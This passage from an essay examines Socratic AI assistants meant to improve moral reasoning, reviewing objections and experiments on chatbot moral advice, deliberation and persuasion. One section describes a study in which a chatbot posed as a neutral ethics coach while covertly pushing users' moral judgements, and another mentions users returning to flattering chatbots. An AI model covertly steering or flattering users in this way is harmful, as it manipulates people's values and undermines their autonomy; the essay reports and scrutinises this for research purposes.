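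These are good reasons not to defer habitually, but they don't show that deference is always wrong. If Elena's patient is in danger, she should probably follow sound advice at once and understand it later. There is also a gap between the theory and the design it supports, because Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as an improvement in moral motivation, while the Socratic assistant trains reasoning. They also need to show that people who understand moral reasons will care more about acting on them, which is about as uncertain as Lara's hope that arguments will motivate people.

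Landes and colleagues also say that the user's attitude matters as much as the form of the output. A flat statement can start someone thinking. For example, an apparent claim that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure might help users notice and reject a bad reason of their own. A pointed question can also carry authority, which counts against Landes and colleagues' later suggestion that dialogue by itself keeps people from treating the assistant as an authority. Their point about attitude also weakens Lara's argument, because a recommendation with reasons need not leave a critical user passive.

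The assistant also has to be worth listening to. When Rahij jokes that Sonja should check her statistics, she laughs and forgets it, but when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing, she has reason to check. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that it will be hard to give a machine this kind of credibility without making it an authority. They add that people expect their digital assistants to make life easier.

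*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* reaches a similar conclusion about conversational recommender systems. Dialogue slows people down, but they can still answer every question according to whichever desire is strongest at the moment. The paper therefore proposes a "second friction", in which the chatbot asks more searching questions. This would make a recommender more Socratic, though users in a hurry might switch to one that asks less of them.

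### Depending on the questions

In a 2023 interview with Nautilus, Jon Rueda, who supports the Socratic assistant, said that AI could manipulate people or influence their character, and that they might become dependent on it, defer to its ethical advice and lose moral skills. He was especially cautious about children, whose autonomy is still developing, although he noted that other technologies already manipulate them and that good tools might help. He also acknowledged that his optimistic article with Rodríguez-López left out some concerns, including what happens to the data from conversations with the assistant.

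Rueda was worried about people who defer to advice. A Socratic assistant could create a different kind of dependence, in which users still do their own thinking but wait for the assistant to prompt it. Elena answered every question herself, but the assistant noticed that she had only Tom's word about the patient, remembered her earlier judgement and saw that she was tired. If it always does this for her, she may become better at answering questions but worse at noticing when to ask them. She might also stop trusting any decision she has not checked with it. She would then lack the confidence that Lara counts as part of self-determination, however good her reasoning was.

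Lara and Rodríguez-López worry that constant questioning could undermine users' confidence, so they propose that the assistant also point out users' achievements. This may help, but people who need the assistant to tell them that they reason well have another reason to keep using it.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Many people rely all their lives on a friend who asks awkward questions, and nobody thinks they are less autonomous for it. Such reliance is a problem if they can't manage when the friend is away, or if the friend might exploit them. An assistant could prepare its users for its absence by asking fewer questions as they improve, or by having them guess its next question. But a company that earns money from frequent use has little incentive to build this, and the finding that people return to flattering chatbots suggests that the market may reward the opposite.

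### Safeguards

Neira Castro (2024), in *De la biomejora moral a la IA para la mejora moral*, proposes three criteria for making a moral assistant safe and effective. In the article, which he wrote during a placement with one of the Granada group's projects, he defends SocrAI as a safer response to global risks than bioenhancement. His main objection to bioenhancement is that it is self-defeating, because if people are morally unfit to handle powerful technologies, they are also unfit to handle the ones meant to improve them.

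His criteria are reversibility, progressive implementation and scalability. Reversibility means developers can disable one or all versions of the assistant if they prove harmful. Progressive implementation means they start with a simple chatbot and add features such as sensors and virtual reality only as tests show each stage is safe. Scalability means the system can take in better technology through updates and spread quickly to many users. He hopes that using the assistant will become socially desirable, and that widespread fact-checking will make it harder for politicians and the media to deny problems such as climate change.

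The first two criteria are sensible, but they protect against faults in the machine more than against changes in its users. A developer can withdraw a program in a day, but a person who has lost the habit of moral reflection may need years to recover it. Gradual introduction would help guard against this loss only if the tests measured how well people reason without the assistant. Scalability is mainly needed for effectiveness, and it makes safety harder to achieve because a flaw spreads to as many people as a benefit.

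Neira Castro admits that nothing can guarantee that the assistant won't manipulate its users or let their moral abilities atrophy. He thinks both risks are smaller with SocrAI because it doesn't argue for a particular decision and any improvement has to come from the users. Lara makes the same argument, and it has the same weak point here. Neira Castro also suggests that people may one day stop regarding moral atrophy as a problem because their values will change, but this isn't reassuring, since people who had lost the ability to judge such things might not miss it.

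His ideas for encouraging people to use the assistant are harder to reconcile with autonomy. They include shop discounts, tax reductions and online reputation systems that reward people who use it to improve their deliberation and conduct. He accepts that these incentives would be an external motive, and he warns in a footnote that enhancement technologies can create social pressure and discriminate against people who refuse them. People who answer Socratic questions to get a tax reduction will probably learn to give the answers that end the conversation.

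### Does help cheapen moral achievement?

A further objection would apply even if the assistant made nobody dependent. Critics of doping and study drugs say that such aids cheapen what people achieve with them. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, ask whether this is also true of becoming a better person. The objection's premises are that an achievement is valuable or praiseworthy only if it depends substantially on one's own effort and ability, and that enhancers undermine that contribution. Climbing a mountain, for example, is an achievement in a way that taking a helicopter to the summit is not.

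In their thought experiment, Alison and Beth are both bad-tempered, xenophobic and dishonest. Alison spends years improving her character, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the same, equally lasting beliefs, attitudes and dispositions. Gordon and colleagues accept that Beth's achievement may be worth less than Alison's. But they regard such a pill as unrealistic, and distinguish "determinative" enhancers, which would cause improvement on their own, from "adjunctive" ones, which help people improve through reflection and effort. They count Socratic AI as adjunctive, along with some uses of psychedelics and virtual reality. If it works roughly as its supporters hope, users still have to reflect and make an effort, so the objection loses most of its force.

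This seems right, though it depends on how people use the assistant. Someone who argues with it and changes their mind deserves about as much credit as a student with a good tutor, but a user who waits for it to find each flaw and then agrees has done much less.

Beth's case is also a problem for Lara. If the pill leaves her as responsive to moral reasons as Alison, she should be just as capable of deciding for herself from then on, even though she was entirely passive while it worked. Her passivity would then make her achievement less impressive, but it would not prevent the enhancement. Lara can reply that nobody knows how to make such a pill, and he says much the same about milder ones. But this reply is about current technology and does not show that people can gain autonomy only by working for it.

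Gordon and colleagues add that a lesser achievement may still be worth having. They argue that plausibly no one should suffer mistreatment while Alison slowly improves herself. Her family and colleagues would presumably agree, and might wish she had taken the pill too.

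## What do experiments with chatbots show about the proposal?

Nobody seems to have published a trial of SocrAI, or of any other assistant built to Lara's design. Such a trial would mainly need to test his prediction that people who practise with the assistant will learn to reflect well without it. But several experiments are relevant to parts of the proposal. In some, a chatbot gives moral advice or tries to change moral opinions, and in others it asks people questions about their own views.

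### Moral advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice because the advice is well argued. Their 1,269 participants considered a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing the stranger would be right, each participant read a short piece of advice. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", which gave eight conditions. ChatGPT had written all of the advice in December 2022, when it would still produce arguments for either side.

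The table gives the percentage of participants in each condition who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Stated source | Advice to push, with reasons | Advice to push, no reasons | Advice against, with reasons | Advice against, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70 | 77 | 27 | 23 |
| Moral advisor | 75 | 78 | 18 | 19 |

ChatGPT's advice had a very large effect on participants, but the researchers detected no increase in how likely they were to follow it when it came with an argument. Participants did notice the arguments, since they rated the advice as more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29).

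Krügel and colleagues think that people in a dilemma take any advice because it spares them a painful choice, and then persuade themselves that the advice was good. As evidence, they note that people who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice found it more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), even though they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. This explanation is possible, but people in 2023 may instead have expected less of a chatbot and been impressed by a sensible answer. The published version, *Justification optional*, claims only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

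These results are a problem for advisors that give answers. Lara and Deckers object that users of such advisors can follow recommendations without understanding them. Explaining the recommendations is the obvious remedy, but it may do little to make users more careful if they accept unexplained advice just as readily.

The experiment does not quite prove this. It included no deliberately bad arguments, so participants may have weighed the reasons and found them acceptable. It also covered only one dilemma and had no group that judged without advice, and participants could not talk to the chatbot. Because the chatbot asked no questions, the study gives no evidence that questions would work better.

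### A persuader that asks questions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that tried to change people's minds with a method that looks uncomfortably Socratic. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they spent five minutes with a chatbot that ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight acts again.

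For four of the acts, the chatbot was instructed to discuss the act and shift the participant's rating. It had to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and pick a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5. It was instructed to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to raise moral considerations through questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, a second chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. It was also instructed to be neutral and empathetic, but was given no moral aim.

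When the persuader aimed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it aimed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings in the control condition barely moved. The effect on how much punishment people wanted was weaker and inconsistent.

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly. Their evidence that nobody noticed the influence is also weak. They report no direct question about it, and infer it from participants liking the two chatbots equally and finding them equally convincing. People can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them.

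A more serious problem is that no participant discussed the same acts with a truly neutral chatbot. The persuader always pushed ratings away from the participant's starting side of the scale, and five minutes of thinking about both sides of a case might move ratings in the same direction. So it is unclear how much of the change came from the hidden aim and how much from the discussion.

Even so, the study shows that a chatbot can try to persuade users without its conversational style revealing it. The persuasive chatbot was polite, asked open questions and never told anyone what to think. Users could not have distinguished it from Lara's assistant by its style, because the two differed in instructions that users never saw.

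### Why moderation is not better reasoning

*Beyond argumentation*, a 2025 working paper by José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford, reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 5,000 participants. The chatbot asked people to give the arguments for their own view on a contested American policy. Braley (2025) registered the plan in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*. Under the plan, the chatbot would ask open questions and offer no opinions, and dialogues would last only two minutes on average.

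The first experiment concerned gun purchases by people with mental illness. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflective paragraph, talking to a chatbot about one's emotions, or having a chatbot correct one's grammar. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, where supporters of the two parties already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, took cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party.

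A move towards the middle does not by itself show that Socratic AI improved someone's reasoning. Someone who goes from strong to mild opposition may have found a flaw in their argument, but they may also have grown tired of defending it or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Someone who reasons well may keep the same view for better reasons, or end up with a more extreme one. The moderate position can also be wrong. In a country divided over whether to imprison a religious minority, it might be to imprison half of its members.

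Teng's persuader also moved people towards the middle, as instructed. Such a shift is therefore not enough to tell good questioning from manipulation. It may not even make people more tolerant, since Argyle (2025) found that persuasive messages could moderate attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how people treat their political opponents.

In the Stanford experiments, Braley had registered the thoughtfulness of people's arguments as a primary outcome, alongside changes of position. But an analysis of the conversations attributed the moderation to people considering other perspectives more, not to better arguments. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, suggest that humility may matter more than superior arguments. That may be true for a democracy that needs compromise. By Lara's standard the result is a partial success,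 because he wants users to understand other people's points of view but also to be consistent, precise and well informed.

At a follow-up a month later, the effects had persisted only in part and had hardly spread to issues that participants had not discussed with the chatbot. If participants had learned to examine their opinions, they should have become a little better at examining all of them, though two minutes of practice may have been too little for that.

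### Discussions with and without the chatbot

The closest test of the Socratic idea so far comes from Google DeepMind and MIT. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

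Before the discussion, members of 128 groups each spent seven minutes with a chatbot that ran on Gemma 4, an open Google model. It asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It took no side, and when people wanted facts, it suggested looking them up. Members of another 132 groups answered similar questions alone in writing, and the remaining 131 groups watched an unrelated video. The discussion took place without the chatbot.

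Li and colleagues scored each discussion on an index of deliberative quality, with higher scores for justified claims, respect for other people and their arguments, and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with more extreme positions than the video did. The gains from the chatbot appeared only in groups whose members disagreed.

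This supports Lara's preference for dialogue over a list of questions. It is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result, since the discussion improved but opinions changed no more than in the other conditions. In all three conditions, people moved by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale from start to finish. Chatbot users moved earlier, with 30% changing their rating before the discussion began, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not steer anyone. This is reassuring, though the group discussion could have hidden some earlier steering.

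The study does not show that anyone acquired a skill. The discussion came soon after the chatbot session and dealt with the same policy, so people may just have arrived with their points prepared. A smaller worry is that Gemma 4 both asked the questions and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to ways of talking that people had picked up from it. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second model and, for 108 messages, with human judgements, and found them reliable. The index also favours people who seek consensus, though someone with a good argument against the majority may be right not to seek it.

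In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss in groups whether a driverless car should protect its passengers first, protect pedestrians first, or treat all lives equally. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and a GPT-5 agent that posed as a human and was either supportive or contrarian.

Students with a supportive AI teammate made more claims in which they both gave reasons and admitted limits. Those with a contrarian AI teammate kept discussing a slightly wider range of moral considerations. Students' final decisions depended mostly on their initial views, and the justifications they gave afterwards were hardly more complex. The improvement was mainly in the conversation while the AI was taking part. The comparison is imperfect because the groups with an AI had one student fewer.

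The contrarian agent, which questioned people's assumptions, was more like Socrates, but the supportive agent improved the quality of claims more. Neither was a Socratic assistant, so this result does not refute Lara's view that people would get used to an emotionally cold teacher, but it is a reason to test a warm version of the assistant too.

### A trial that would test the proposal

A decisive trial would compare three kinds of teaching over several weeks. One group would discuss moral cases with a Socratic chatbot, another with a chatbot that recommends an answer and explains it, and a third with a trained philosopher who asks questions as the Socratic chatbot does. Both chatbots should run on the same model, and all three groups should discuss the same cases by text for the same length of time. The philosopher is necessary because Lara asks whether AI can improve people more than human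 instruction can, and none of these experiments included a human teacher. A fourth group that only wrote down its thoughts would show whether any of the teaching helped.

Everyone would then work on new cases alone, once soon after the teaching and again about three months later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a similar schedule. Participants judged a set of dilemmas alone, a week later discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that favoured either moral duties or good consequences, and two weeks after that judged the first set alone again. Researchers can use that schedule to detect a lasting change in which side people take, but to detect better reasoning they would need written answers and raters who do not know each writer's group. The raters should give credit for spotting a missing fact, an ambiguous word or a conflict with an earlier judgement, and for answering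 the strongest objection, whatever conclusion the writer reaches.

Some of the cases should come without prompting. For example, researchers could have participants read about Elena and Tom and see who notices that Elena has only Tom's word that the patient is all right. This would identify people who have become good at answering questions but have stopped asking them. Another task could test whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one when both support the same conclusion. The researchers should also check whether the Socratic group's opinions drift in one direction, and ask its members whether they felt pushed.

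The trial would have to be large. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), comparing two groups takes roughly n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² people in each, where d is the effect size. An effect of 0.3, about what Li and colleagues found immediately after the chatbot session, would need 175 people per group. An effect that has to last three months will probably be smaller, and an effect of 0.2 would need 392. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* lost 21% of its participants in three weeks, so it would be wise to start with at least 500 per group. Giving everyone in the human group six half-hour sessions would then take 1,500 hours of philosophers' time. A first trial could avoid this by leaving that group out and testing only whether people learn more from questions than from answers.

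If the Socratic group reasoned better only while using the chatbot, the assistant would be a useful aid but not a form of training. If the Socratic group still did better than the other groups three months later, that would support Lara's prediction. If the group that received answers did just as well, defenders of the Socratic design could no longer say that it teaches people more. They would have to argue that working out one's own answer is valuable in itself.
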